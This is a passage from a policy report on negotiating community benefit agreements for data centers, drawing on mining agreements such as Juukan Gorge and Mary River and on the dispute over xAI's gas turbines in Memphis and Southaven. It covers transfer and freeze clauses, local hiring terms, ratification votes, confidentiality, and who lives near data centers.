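Data centers may change hands several times during a 20-year agreement. The strictest mining agreements forbid the owner to sell its share of the project until the buyer has signed a deed accepting every obligation, so the community does not have to pursue a new owner that denies responsibility.

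Even a strict clause on transferring the agreement may not apply to a corporate takeover, because the buyer acquires the company that signed the contract and that company's obligations continue. The Raglan mine passed through takeovers from Falconbridge to Xstrata in 2006 and then to Glencore in 2013. A community that wants a say in a takeover needs a clause that also covers a change of control.

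Many data center agreements let the developer transfer its obligations to another company in the same group without the local government's consent. Companies have legitimate reasons for this, such as lenders, who often want each building in a separate company so that trouble at one does not endanger the others. But the new company may own little beyond the building and its debts. Marysville's agreement also releases the old owner from liability once it gives notice, so a rich company could hand its promises to one with no money to keep them.

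Cedar Rapids requires the city's consent to a transfer and a written acceptance of the obligations, but makes exceptions for affiliates, tenants and a transfer of the developer's assets. Frederick County's stricter draft required the county's written approval for any transfer, though the county could not unreasonably withhold it. The draft also bound all later owners of the land and required lenders with the power to sell the property to put the county's rights ahead of their own.

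A town can allow a transfer to an affiliate if the parent company guarantees the obligations or the letter of credit stays in place. Lancaster's draft allows a sale without the city's consent, but the bank would still owe the secured payments.

### Protection from later rules

Developers want enforceable promises too. The most valuable may be a regulatory freeze, in which the local government agrees not to apply new rules to the project.

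The freeze in DeKalb, Illinois, works only in the developer's favor. Ordinances that the city passes after approving the project apply to it only if the developer accepts them, so the developer can accept looser rules and ignore stricter ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement also has no decibel limit or provision for noise tests. If the data center is louder than expected, the city cannot fix the problem with a new noise ordinance.

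Frederick County's rejected draft went further. It defined "Impairing Actions" as any zoning, regulatory or legislative step that reduced density, restricted the use of the site or otherwise undermined the developer's ability to build. Such a step would automatically have put the county in breach and paused the developer's own deadlines while it lasted. After 60 days, the developer could have sought damages, but only once the parties had tried non-binding arbitration. A future council might have dropped a reasonable rule to avoid that risk.

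Lancaster's freeze is narrower. The city was writing new zoning rules for data centers when it negotiated the agreement, and the draft exempts both campuses from them. The west campus loses the exemption if its owner does not submit development plans within two years.

A freeze can be fair if it covers only what the developer needs to build, such as the permitted use, height and floor area. It should leave the town free to pass health and safety rules, and it should end if the developer breaks its promises. The Inuit parties at Raglan had similar protection, because their promise not to obstruct the mine held only while the company met its own obligations. The NAACP's *Community Benefits Agreement Template*, written for data centers, also preserves the community's right to sue over physical harm or property damage and to take part in official proceedings if the project changes significantly.

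### Rewriting a hiring promise

Lancaster's draft commits the owners to "use good faith efforts to hire local residents" and to set their own percentage goals. An owner that never advertised a job locally would probably be in breach. But one that held a job fair and hired no residents might not be, and the city would have to prove what more the owner could have done.

The wording below is an illustration, not legal advice for a particular state. The example campus has 150 workers, the number Lancaster expects at each of its two campuses.

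| Element | Enforceable wording |
|---|---|
| Duty | From the second year of operation, local residents will work at least 40% of all paid hours at the campus each year, including contractors' hours. |
| Definition | A local resident is a person who lived in the city for the six months before starting work at the campus. |
| Information | The developer will give the city payroll totals every quarter. An auditor whom the city chooses and the developer pays will check them each year. |
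| Exception | The auditor will exclude the hours of any job that the developer advertised through the city's job center for 30 days without receiving a qualified local applicant. |
| Payment | For every 2,000 hours below the target, the developer will pay $15,000 into a local training fund within 30 days of the audit. |
| Security | The developer will maintain a letter of credit for $900,000. |
| Right to sue | The city or the residents' coalition that signs this agreement may enforce it. If either wins, the developer will pay its reasonable legal costs. |
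| Sale | The developer will not transfer the campus until the new owner signs a deed accepting these terms. |

If each person works 2,000 hours a year, the campus has 300,000 paid hours, and residents must work 120,000 of them. If they work only 80,000, the shortfall is 40,000 hours, or 20 full-time jobs, and the developer owes $300,000. At St. Louis's rate of $2,000 per missing job, it would owe $40,000. If the developer hired no residents, it would owe $900,000, which is why the letter of credit is for that amount.

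The city should base the $15,000 on costs it can document, such as those of training one resident and finding that person a comparable job. American courts generally enforce a payment that the parties set in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they can refuse to enforce a penalty. The NAACP template proposes $1,000 to $2,500 a day for reporting failures and calls these sums monetary penalties, a label that may prompt a legal challenge. A defensible figure may be too low to change the developer's hiring, but it would pay for the training.

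The exception matters because a developer is unlikely to guarantee 40% if few residents have the right skills. The NAACP template handles this less well. It requires residents to fill at least half the jobs but lets the developer instead show that it made "all good-faith efforts", which brings back the original problem. The example would be better if it included another of the template's clauses, which treats an independent auditor's finding of a breach as evidence unless the developer disproves it.

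The hiring promise may also be less open to legal challenge if the developer makes it to the coalition rather than the city. In *United Building and Construction Trades Council v. Camden* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a New Jersey city's rule requiring residents to make up at least 40% of the workforce on city construction projects could be challenged under the constitutional clause that protects citizens of other states from discrimination. The clause restricts governments, so it is less likely to invalidate a hiring target that a private coalition negotiates with a developer.

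## Who signs for the community, and what is kept secret

In these agreements, "community" can mean the people who live near a project or the people who share rights in its land, and the two groups only partly overlap. Attawapiskat First Nation was the closest community to the Victor diamond mine. In 2009, it had more than 2,800 members, but only about 1,500 lived on its reserve, according to the Canadian Business Ethics Research Network's *The Victor Mine* (2011). Some families in Kashechewan and Fort Albany lived farther from the mine but had ancestral trap lines that crossed the site.

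At an American data center, the community usually means the residents of the city or county that signs, which may exclude a family across the road. The bodies that sign for these different communities have different powers:

| Who signs | Whom the agreement binds | Do members vote on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Band council, the government of a First Nation in Canada | The First Nation | Often, though the law generally does not require a vote on a mining agreement |
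| Land claims organization, such as the Qikiqtani Inuit Association | The Inuit it represents under the treaty | Usually not, but they elect its board |
| Native title group in Australia, through an ILUA | All native title holders in the area, after registration | The group must authorize it, by traditional custom or a process it agrees on |
| City or county council | The local government | Rarely |
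| Residents' coalition | Only the groups that sign | Depends on the coalition's rules |

A coalition cannot sign away the rights of neighbors who never joined it, so a developer that satisfies the coalition may still face a lawsuit from someone else. An Indigenous Land Use Agreement (ILUA) binds even people who voted against it, so the fairness of the vote matters much more.

### The vote in Attawapiskat

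De Beers held more than 100 community meetings, used local translators and paid for outside advisers to the communities, the Canadian Business Ethics Research Network reports. Attawapiskat's members ratified the agreement on June 21, 2005, with 85.5% in favor, according to Windspeaker's *Proposed diamond mine could brings benefits* (2005). The band council then approved it unanimously, Canadian Mining Journal reported.

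The 85.5% figure does not show how many people voted. Mike Koostachin, a band member who helped start a later blockade, gave Choyt a rough count for *The Attawapiskat and the Blockades at the De Beers’ Victor Diamond Mine*. He remembered about 270 votes in favor and 80 to 90 against, and put turnout at less than 20%. Those numbers imply about 76% support, so either his memory or the official figure is wrong. His turnout figure seems to compare about 355 votes with a total membership of 1,800 to 2,000, which would include children, so turnout among eligible voters was probably higher.

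Even a high turnout would not have shown that voters knew the terms. In February 2009, protesters blocked the winter road to the mine for 18 days. They wanted a review of the ratification and full disclosure of the agreement to the members, according to Wawatay News' *Canada* (2009). The council, which had signed the agreement more than three years earlier, promised to distribute it immediately. The Canadian Business Ethics Research Network, whose account is generally favorable to De Beers, traces many of the protesters' complaints to poor communication between the council and its members. The agreement paid for a coordinator to help carry it out, but the job was still vacant after five years.

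A community could require a minimum turnout. Attawapiskat's council in effect applied one when it rejected a new election code because only 74 of 2,166 eligible voters had cast ballots, Wawatay News reported. But a fixed minimum lets opponents defeat an agreement by staying home. A better safeguard may be to give every member the full text, or at least an independent summary, several weeks before the vote and publish the turnout with the result.

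De Beers also began by negotiating with too few communities. The regional Cree council had advised it to consult Attawapiskat, the nearest First Nation. Moose Cree, Kashechewan and Fort Albany objected that the project affected their lands too, and De Beers eventually signed agreements with all three. Moose Cree's members approved theirs with 85% in favor, according to De Beers Canada (2007). Kashechewan and Fort Albany did not sign their joint agreement until December 2009, after the mine had opened, so they lost the chance to bargain before construction. Koostachin complained that the later agreements made Attawapiskat compete with its neighbors for jobs. Including more affected communities can therefore reduce what the closest one receives.

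### The disputed vote on the Carmichael coal mine

The Carmichael mine in central Queensland shows how a nearly unanimous vote can leave a group divided. The Indian company Adani wanted an ILUA with the Wangan and Jagalingou people, who had a registered native title claim over the area. In April 2016, attendees at a meeting in Maryborough voted 294 to 1 in favor.

Opponents had boycotted the meeting. They said the group had already rejected Adani's offers in 2012 and 2014, and that many of the people who voted were not members. Adani had paid for the meeting, including attendees' travel. This is common because members of a native title group often live far apart, but it gave opponents another reason to distrust the result.

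Only seven of the twelve people who represented the claim group in its legal dealings signed the ILUA. In February 2017, the Federal Court ruled in a case from Western Australia that all of a group's representatives had to sign. The ruling put the Carmichael agreement and many others in doubt. Parliament changed the law four months later so that a majority was generally enough, and the ILUA was on the official register by December. The Federal Court rejected the opponents' challenge in 2018, and they lost their appeal in 2019.

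The courts upheld the agreement, but the vote is weak evidence that the group wanted the mine. The National Native Title Tribunal had ruled in 2015 that Queensland could grant the mining leases without an agreement, so voting no at the Maryborough meeting would quite possibly not have stopped the mine.

The case also shows the risk of giving each representative a veto. If all twelve had been required to sign, one person could have blocked an agreement that everyone else wanted. Majority rule avoids this, but the result then depends on who can vote. A group should settle its membership before a developer arrives, because any later decision about who belongs may change the result.

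### Why mining agreements are confidential

When De Beers and Attawapiskat reached their agreement in 2005, neither would say how much the company would pay, according to *De Beers Canada Signs Deal Over Ontario Mine* (Robinson, 2005). Koostachin recalled a promise of $1 million at signing and $2 million a year. *Shadow of the Headframe* (Lean, 2014), a thesis accompanying a documentary about the community, cites a report of $28.5 million over 12 years, or about $2.4 million a year. *First Nations must 'learn from' De Beers deal* (Porter, 2013) reported that trust fund documents showed annual payments of about $2 million. The figures may differ because of one-time payments or because they include different things, but members could not check without the contract.

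Companies usually want confidentiality to protect their plans and finances. They also do not want the next community to learn what the last one received. A company that has negotiated ten agreements knows what all ten communities accepted, while a First Nation negotiating its first may know only the offer it has received.

Many First Nations also ask for confidentiality because they fear that the federal government will cut their funding if it learns how much they receive from a mine. The government has exempted income from these agreements when calculating a First Nation's own revenue, but that could change, and the welfare reductions near the Ekati mine give communities reason to worry. Some agreements also describe sacred places that a community does not want outsiders to find.

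Canada has already ended some of this secrecy. Since 2017, a federal law has required mining companies to report their payments to Indigenous governments, the information that many communities most want to protect. The reports do not include hiring targets, environmental protections or promises not to sue, although knowing these terms would help other communities negotiate.

Stan Beardy, then Ontario regional chief of the Assembly of First Nations, told Porter that other First Nations should learn from the Victor agreement. A community offered 0.5% of a mine's revenue would have a stronger case for a larger share if it knew that the Mary River agreement pays 1.19% of net sales revenue. The percentages are not exactly comparable, but the gap is large enough to justify questioning the offer.

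### What publication changed in Nunavut

Some Inuit organizations and mining companies in Nunavut have chosen to publish their agreements. The Kivalliq Inuit Association's agreements with Agnico Eagle expressly rule out confidentiality. The Mary River agreement lets either party disclose its terms, and the Qikiqtani Inuit Association did so in 2015. The agreement also requires arbitration decisions to be published, so the public could read how arbitrators resolved a royalty dispute in 2017.

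Publishing the Kivalliq agreements seems to have helped the next negotiation. In February 2018, the Qikiqtani association's president, PJ Akeeagok, told its board that it could look to them for ideas. The revised Mary River agreement that followed in October had stronger measures for meeting Inuit hiring targets, more detailed training programs and a larger role for community counselors. All three resembled terms in the Kivalliq agreements. The association might have asked for them anyway, but it would have had much more trouble finding out what its neighbors had won if the agreements hadn't been published.

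Residents of Pond Inlet, near the mine, could also object to specific terms at regulatory hearings. The association reported in detail on the agreement's problems before renegotiating it. Publishing the agreement did not end residents' distrust of the association, but it let them make more precise complaints than Attawapiskat's protesters could in 2009.

Nunavut's Inuit organizations are unusually well placed to publish their contracts. A major mine needs their agreement, so a company can't easily punish them for publishing by refusing to sign. A First Nation without that protection may reasonably accept secrecy in return for better terms. It could still ask for the right to show the contract to its own members and share the nonfinancial terms with other communities.

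### Juukan Gorge

Confidentiality did much more damage at Juukan Gorge, in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, because the agreement also restricted the traditional owners' ability to seek legal protection. The traditional owners are the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) people. People had used one of the gorge's two rock shelters for at least 46,000 years.

The PKKP signed a participation agreement with the mining company Rio Tinto in 2011. In return for payments and other benefits, they supported its iron ore mining on their land. The agreement limited what they could say publicly and how freely they could oppose the company's operations.

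Rio Tinto considered four designs for expanding its Brockman 4 mine, three of which would have avoided the shelters. It chose the fourth, which gave it access to about eight million more tonnes of ore, worth roughly A$135 million. The company later admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that it had not told the PKKP about the other three.

In 2013, the state's Aboriginal affairs minister gave Rio Tinto permission to destroy the shelters. The state's 1972 heritage law gave the traditional owners no right of appeal. Archaeologists excavated the site the next year and found thousands of objects, including a 4,000-year-old piece of plaited hair. DNA tests linked the hair to living PKKP people. The law had no procedure for reconsidering the permission in light of these finds.

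In May 2020, the PKKP asked to visit the gorge and learned that Rio Tinto had already begun placing explosives. Carol Meredith, the chief executive of their corporation, told the inquiry that when they tried to stop the blast, Rio Tinto's lawyers reminded them of the agreement's limits. She said the PKKP needed the company's permission to ask the federal government for an emergency declaration, and had to give 30 days' notice. Only days remained, and Rio Tinto said it could not safely remove the explosives. It destroyed the shelters on May 24.

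The inquiry's interim report, *Never Again* (December 2020), found Rio Tinto's conduct inexcusable and blamed weak state and federal laws. It called on Rio Tinto to compensate the PKKP and rebuild the shelter as far as possible. It also called on mining companies to stop enforcing gag clauses. The final report, *A Way Forward* (October 2021), recommended a new national heritage law, designed with Indigenous people. Rio Tinto's chief executive and two other senior executives lost their jobs.

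Western Australia replaced its 1972 heritage law in July 2023, but abandoned the new one within weeks, after farmers and other landowners objected. It restored the old law with amendments, including one that lets native title parties seek a review of a minister's decision. Rio Tinto said it would not enforce clauses that stop traditional owners from speaking publicly about heritage. In 2022 it agreed to fund a foundation for the PKKP, but did not publish the amount. In June 2025 the two sides signed a co-management agreement that involves the PKKP in mine planning from the start.

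The PKKP might have failed to stop the blast even without the restrictions, since the state had approved it and the federal minister could have refused to act. But the clauses delayed them when they had almost no time left. Publishing a contract doesn't remove this danger. The Kivalliq agreements are public, and they too generally bar the Inuit association from legal action intended to delay the mine. A safer promise not to oppose a project would make exceptions for emergencies and important new information, such as the discoveries of 2014.

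### Nondisclosure agreements for data centers

Data center developers often ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before telling them who will use the site. In Pima County, Arizona, the public knew one proposal only as "Project Blue". The county's supervisors voted in June 2025 to sell and rezone land for it while an NDA kept officials from naming the expected user. Reporters then found Amazon's cloud computing business named in a county document. In August, Tucson's council voted unanimously against annexation, which would have given the site city water.

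A developer has a good reason for secrecy while it is buying land, because owners will raise their prices if they know a very rich company is the buyer. Once the company controls the site, that reason mostly disappears, and secrecy mainly leaves residents less time to study the project and organize.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that a zoning ordinance goes through a public comment period, while officials can negotiate a community benefits agreement with fewer chances for residents to comment. A resident may therefore have more say over a general noise ordinance than over the noise limit for the data center next door, if that limit is set only in an agreement.

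Some agreements also restrict what the public can learn after signing, as the Federation of American Scientists found:

| Agreement | Terms on disclosure |
|---|---|
| DeKalb, Illinois | Building plans are confidential, and the developer can review records requests, redact documents or decide to withhold information |
| El Paso, Texas | The developer can mark documents confidential when someone requests public records |
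| Festus, Missouri | The agreement goes on the public record within 90 days of signing, but the developer has no continuing duty to report |
| Frederick County, Maryland (rejected draft) | The agreement becomes public once recorded, and any amendment needs a public hearing |

DeKalb's terms are the most troubling because the developer also agrees to defend the city or cover its costs if someone sues over the release of records. This protects the city's budget, but it gives officials little reason to question a weak claim of confidentiality. A contract can't override a state's public records law, so a resident could still challenge a refusal, but few will pay a lawyer to obtain information such as how loud a building's fans are.

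In its September report, the federation says it obtained the nine agreements other than Lancaster's through public records requests, but its August post says most of the eight it had found by then were publicly available. Even a public document may be hard to find if it is titled something like "Annexation and Development Agreement" and is attached to a council agenda.

Local officials need to see these agreements as much as residents do. Nearly all the local government staff the federation interviewed had wondered who else had dealt with a data center, and they relied mainly on informal calls to other communities. They are in much the same position as a First Nation negotiating its first mining agreement. A state could help by keeping a public library of signed agreements, which would cost little because local governments already have the documents.

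Some legislators want to restrict NDAs. Florida's Senate Bill 484, as filed for the 2026 session, would bar government agencies from signing contracts that stop them from telling the public about a proposed data center. Most of the twelve state measures that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed deal instead with who pays for power and water infrastructure, though some require data centers to report their energy and water use. These reports are useful once a data center is running, but they come too late to help residents decide whether they want it.

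A total ban on NDAs might lead developers to wait longer before approaching officials, who would then have less time to prepare. A narrower law could allow secrecy until the developer files its first application, then require it to name the expected user and disclose its plans for power, water and backup generators. The law could also require a council to publish any agreement at least 30 days before voting on it.

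### Neighbors outside the boundary

Publishing an agreement does little for people who can't vote in the municipality that signs it. A data center at the edge of a city may be closest to homes in the next township. Residents there hear the fans, but the city negotiates the noise limit and receives the tax revenue.

A data center can affect people who live in a different state from the officials who sign the agreement. The AI company xAI installed gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data center in neighboring Memphis, Tennessee. An agreement with Memphis could require xAI to limit pollution from the turbines, but Southaven's residents could not vote out the Memphis officials responsible for enforcing it. They would have to rely on their own city and Mississippi's regulators.

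Contracts can protect people based on how close they live to the site, rather than which local government they live under. Festus's agreement offers a voluntary buyout to certain homeowners within 1,000 feet of the site, from the first project permit until three years after an occupancy permit. Frederick County's rejected draft set its noise limit at the property line, which would have protected people on every side. Neighbors would still have depended on the county to enforce the limit, unless the contract gave them the right to enforce it or their own local government also signed. At Raglan, the two nearest Inuit villages signed alongside Makivvik, the regional organization, so neither village had to rely entirely on it to defend its interests.

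Higher electricity bills are spread too widely for this approach to work. PJM, which runs the power grid across all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of capacity for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers. Households far from any data center pay part of that through their bills. No town can negotiate for all of them, so they depend on state utility commissions and the federal regulator that oversees PJM to protect them.

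## Which communities host data centers, and which can bargain

National studies suggest that many existing American data centers are in areas where people of color make up a larger share of residents than the national average, but the studies do not show that data centers cluster in poor neighborhoods. Newer projects are moving into rural areas, where local governments may have few lawyers or planners to negotiate with a developer.

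### Who lives near data centers

*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) is the broadest study. It matches 5,105 data center campuses, including announced ones, to census tracts, which usually have a few thousand residents each. It compares tracts with existing or planned data centers to all other U.S. tracts.

| Census tracts | Median income | In poverty | Non-Hispanic white | Rural |
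|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center opened 2010–2023 | $95,216 | 14% | 50% | 8% |
| Data center opened 2024–2025 | $112,908 | 9% | 55% | 22% |
| Data center planned for 2026–2030 | $91,608 | 11% | 60% | 41% |
| No data center | About $85,700 | 14% | 58% | 22–23% |

In all three periods, the host tracts had higher incomes than the rest of the country and no more poverty. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that data centers do not systematically go to places with more residents of color either. That is true of the planned sites but not of the oldest group, whose tracts were 50% non-Hispanic white when other tracts averaged 58%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

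A smaller study had a similar finding on race. *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025) examined 550 data centers that appear in US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records, just under 10% of the national total. About 4 million people live within a mile of them. Using census block groups, which are smaller than tracts, the study found that these neighborhoods tended to have more people of color than the national median but were usually not poorer.

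The neighborhoods also had dirtier air than the national median, and the air was worst where more residents were people of color. The study's measures cover pollution from every source, including traffic, so they don't show how much came from data centers. Cities have both more diverse populations and more traffic than the country as a whole, so part of the result may be due to the data centers being in cities. The racial differences were smaller when Hampton and Nost compared neighborhoods with others in the same state.

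Some other claims of unequal siting look weaker when compared with what chance would produce. Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a finding that nearly half of data centers are in tracts with above-normal social vulnerability, a measure that includes poverty and low education. But about half of all tracts would meet that description. Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers* reports that nearly half of 81 data centers in the state were in tracts that scored 7 or more on the state's map of environmental health risks. The map ranks tracts from 1 to 10 in equal groups, so about 40% of tracts score that high.

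### Why the studies disagree

Whether data centers are rural or urban depends on where a researcher draws the line:

| Source | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Rural under the Census Bureau's classification | 13% of existing sites and 67% of planned ones |
| The Daily Yonder | County outside any metropolitan area | About 6% of operating sites and 12% of those in progress |
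| NYU Tandon | Outside any metropolitan or smaller urban area | About 2.5% of sites |

Sources on where data centers are being built define "rural" differently and use different lists of projects. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026) can count a farm as rural even if its county belongs to a metropolitan area. The Daily Yonder and the research described in NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* count the same farm as metropolitan. Pew's definition is probably the most useful for studying bargaining, because the township that must negotiate may be rural even if a large city is 30 miles away. *Most new U.S. data centers planned for rural areas as demand surges* (2026), which reports Pew's figures, adds that 39% of planned projects are in counties with no data center today.

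Site counts also don't measure harm. These averages give a tract with one small server building the same weight as one with a gigawatt campus and its own gas plant, and they miss pollution that spreads beyond the host tract. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024) estimates that backup generators at Virginia's data centers cause $220 million to $300 million in health costs a year, assuming they emit 10% of what their permits allow. About $20 million of this falls on neighboring Montgomery County, Maryland. A similar analysis of noise is not yet possible. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026) found no study linking measured data center noise to residents' health and no map of who is exposed to it.

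Another difficulty is that a community may be disadvantaged before a polluting plant arrives or become so afterward. *Access to Interpretable Data to Support Disproportionate Health Risks from Industrial Releases* describes both possibilities. The company may choose a disadvantaged community because it expects little resistance there, or the plant may lower land values, so that people with money leave and people with fewer choices move in. The first is a problem of siting and consent, but a vote before construction would not prevent the second.

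Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues use 2020 census data for every period, so for a data center that opened in 2012, they measure who lived there eight years later. Their figures for planned sites describe residents before the data centers open, and show no concentration in poor or minority areas. Individual cases can still differ from this average. Mahoney (2026), in *After White Town Rejected Data Center, Developers Targeted Black Area*, describes developers who failed to win approval in a mostly white Georgia county and then proposed a similar campus, with nine data centers, near Black residents in Colleton County, South Carolina.

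### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented case of unequal harm involves xAI, now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI. In 2024 it opened its first large data center, Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis, Tennessee. Freed slaves had founded the nearby neighborhood of Boxtown in 1863. Residents had no rezoning to oppose because the land was already zoned for industry, and the city had no real rules for data centers, according to Word In Black's *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk's Data Center Boom* (2026).

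xAI powered the site with gas turbines. E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* reports that the company argued the turbines needed no air permits because they were small and temporary, and that the county health department agreed. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, calculated that the turbines together had become the county's largest source of smog-forming pollution.

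On July 2, 2025, the health department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines, Tri-State Defender reported. The permit required selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed. After a seven-hour hearing in December, the county's air pollution board voted six to one to end the appeal. According to SELC's timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the board considered the matter moot. xAI told the television station WREG that by then it had shut down all the temporary turbines at the site.

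But xAI had already begun installing a larger fleet of turbines a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data center, Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company in July 2025 that these turbines would not need permits either. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang et al., 2026) reports that the fleet reached about 1.5 gigawatts by May 2026 and 1.8 by July.

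The nearest recently active official nitrogen dioxide monitor was 25 kilometers away, so Qiang and colleagues used satellites to compare the air around the turbines in 2026 with the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers rose by about half, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the country. The increase grew as more turbines arrived, and it extended downwind. Two nearby power plants could not account for it.

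About 116,100 people live in the area with the largest increase, and roughly two-thirds of them are in Tennessee.

| | Pollution hotspot | Shelby County, Tennessee | DeSoto County, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic Black residents | 76% | 52% | 33% |
| Residents below the poverty line | 27% | 18% | 10% |

A national study that used counties would assign these turbines to DeSoto County and record a site with little poverty.

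Qiang and colleagues estimate that the fleet causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year, 18% of them in Mississippi and 35% in Tennessee. This estimate is less certain than the satellite result because it depends on models of emissions, weather and health. It also leaves out several harms, such as childhood asthma and the effects of ozone. Turbines without SCR produced about 98% of the fleet's nitrogen oxides.

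In March 2026, Mississippi approved a permanent plant at the same site with 41 turbines, selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) appealed that permit in April for the NAACP and two local groups (NAACP, 2026). The NAACP also sued xAI and its subsidiary under the federal Clean Air Act for running the temporary turbines without permits. It wants a court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

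The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and asked the judge to dismiss it. She refused in October (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own request and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources (The Next Web, 2026, *Judge rejects xAI's bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over its gas turbines*). State officials had told xAI that the turbines were exempt, but the judge said their view did not bind the court.

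The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not shut down the turbines. The state has given some of them five more months because the permanent plant is late, and its agreement gives the company until July 2027 to remove the temporary turbines. Residents have brought a separate suit over noise, and Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that the companies want the court to dismiss several of its claims.

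### What Memphis and Southaven received

Memphis gave xAI no tax breaks, according to The Center Square's *Memphis leaders excited about revenue from xAI but lawsuit looms*. The city expected $12 million in tax in the first year and passed an ordinance to spend 25% of xAI's city property tax within five miles of the data center. The city is promising its own revenue, so xAI pays no more than it already owed. The company signed no agreement with the neighborhoods.

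The promise also has two large gaps. The City of Memphis' *Ordinance No. 5953* applies only "to the extent so budgeted and appropriated", so a future council can decline to provide the money. And if another public body spends $1 million on the area around the site, the city's amount falls by $1 million. Similarly, the welfare cuts near the Ekati diamond mine meant that new money partly replaced old.

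In July 2026, the mayor proposed how to spend the first $3.28 million. Residents had ranked home repairs first in a city survey, Tri-State Defender reports, and many of the 11,000 homes in the zone were built before 1960. By November the city had set aside $2 million for repairs of up to $25,000 per home (Haslam, 2026, *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back*), enough to cover 80 homes at the maximum amount. Smart City Memphis' *Keeping Boxtown the Land of Broken Dreams the Top Priority* (2025) objects that the five-mile zone is perhaps 35 square miles, while Boxtown is probably less than one.

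Southaven made a more valuable trade, giving xAI's subsidiary a 51-acre site for another data center in return for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city facilities. "They made an offer the city couldn't really refuse," Alderman Charlie Hoots told Strebig (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*. Hoots cast the only vote against the design and wished the city had a data center ordinance. The $40 million is part of the price of the land, not compensation for the turbines.

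Southaven had land that xAI wanted, and Memphis could tax the data centers. People in the Tennessee part of the hotspot could not vote in Southaven, and the power plant did not need their approval. They did have experienced organizers and free lawyers. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) describes a group that represents its clients free of charge. This help was enough to keep a federal lawsuit going, but it came too late for them to bargain over whether the turbines should be brought in.

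### Data centers on or near Indigenous land

Mining law is most directly relevant where a data center affects land in which an Indigenous people holds rights. Even there, a data center may not need some of the government decisions that give those rights practical force. A Canadian mine usually needs a lease for government-owned minerals, and the government must consult affected Indigenous peoples before granting it. A data center on private or municipal land needs no such lease.

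In December 2024, the investor Kevin O'Leary announced plans with the Municipal District of Greenview for Wonder Valley, a group of AI data centers in northwestern Alberta that could eventually use 7.5 gigawatts, mostly from gas. The site is in the territory of Treaty 8, which protects hunting, fishing and trapping. The following month, Chief Sheldon Sunshine of Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation wrote an open letter to Alberta's premier. He objected that the province was promoting the project without having consulted the nation, and warned of harm to its water and treaty rights.

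The British Columbia Court of Appeal held in *Neskonlith Indian Band v. Salmon Arm* (2012) that municipalities do not share the province's duty to consult. A nation may therefore have to wait to be consulted until the developer needs something from the province, such as a water licence or approval for a power plant. Consultation can still change the project then, but the developer and the municipality may already have settled on the site. Sunshine's letter put the objection on record early, but it did not give the nation a veto, and O'Leary continued to promote the project during 2025.

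Treaty rights can be powerful if a nation can afford to enforce them. Blueberry River First Nations, another Treaty 8 signatory, sued British Columbia in 2015 over the combined effects of years of industrial development. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the court ruled that the province had breached the treaty. A 2023 agreement then limited new disturbance and provided for a C$200 million restoration fund. The ruling does not bind Alberta's courts. Nations there could still cite it to challenge a data center's gas wells, pipelines and roads as well as its buildings, but few communities can pay for six years of litigation.

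Woodland Cree First Nation, also in Treaty 8 territory, took a different approach in 2025 when it announced plans with Sovereign Digital Infrastructure for a 650 MW data center near Peace River that the nation would partly own. Ownership could give it a share of the profits and a say in decisions that an IBA usually leaves to the company. Ownership also brings risk, because a nation that borrowed $100 million at 6% to buy its share would owe $6 million a year in interest even if the data center had no customers. The nation's actual return is still unknown.

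American tribes have a much clearer right to refuse a data center on their own land. A developer generally cannot lease tribal trust land without the tribe's consent. In early 2026, the General Council of the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma adopted a moratorium on large data centers on tribal land. The nation did not have to persuade a county council or prove that a particular project would damage its rights.

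That power is much weaker outside tribal land. Under *Montana v. United States* (1981), tribes usually cannot regulate nonmembers on land they own, even inside a reservation, with exceptions for serious threats to the tribe. A developer that a tribe has refused may therefore be able to buy a private parcel nearby and build there. The tribe would then be in much the same position as the Memphis residents across the state line from Southaven.

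In Brazil, the Anacé people have objected to a data center for TikTok at Caucaia, in the state of Ceará. They say nobody consulted them before the state licensed it. Brazil has ratified Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, which requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples about measures that may directly affect them, with the aim of reaching agreement. Like Canada's duty to consult, the convention usually gives them no veto. The Anacé protested in 2025, but TikTok confirmed the investment that December. The Anacé had a right much like the one Sturgeon Lake invoked, but they had not won a pause in the project.

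### How bargaining can widen inequality

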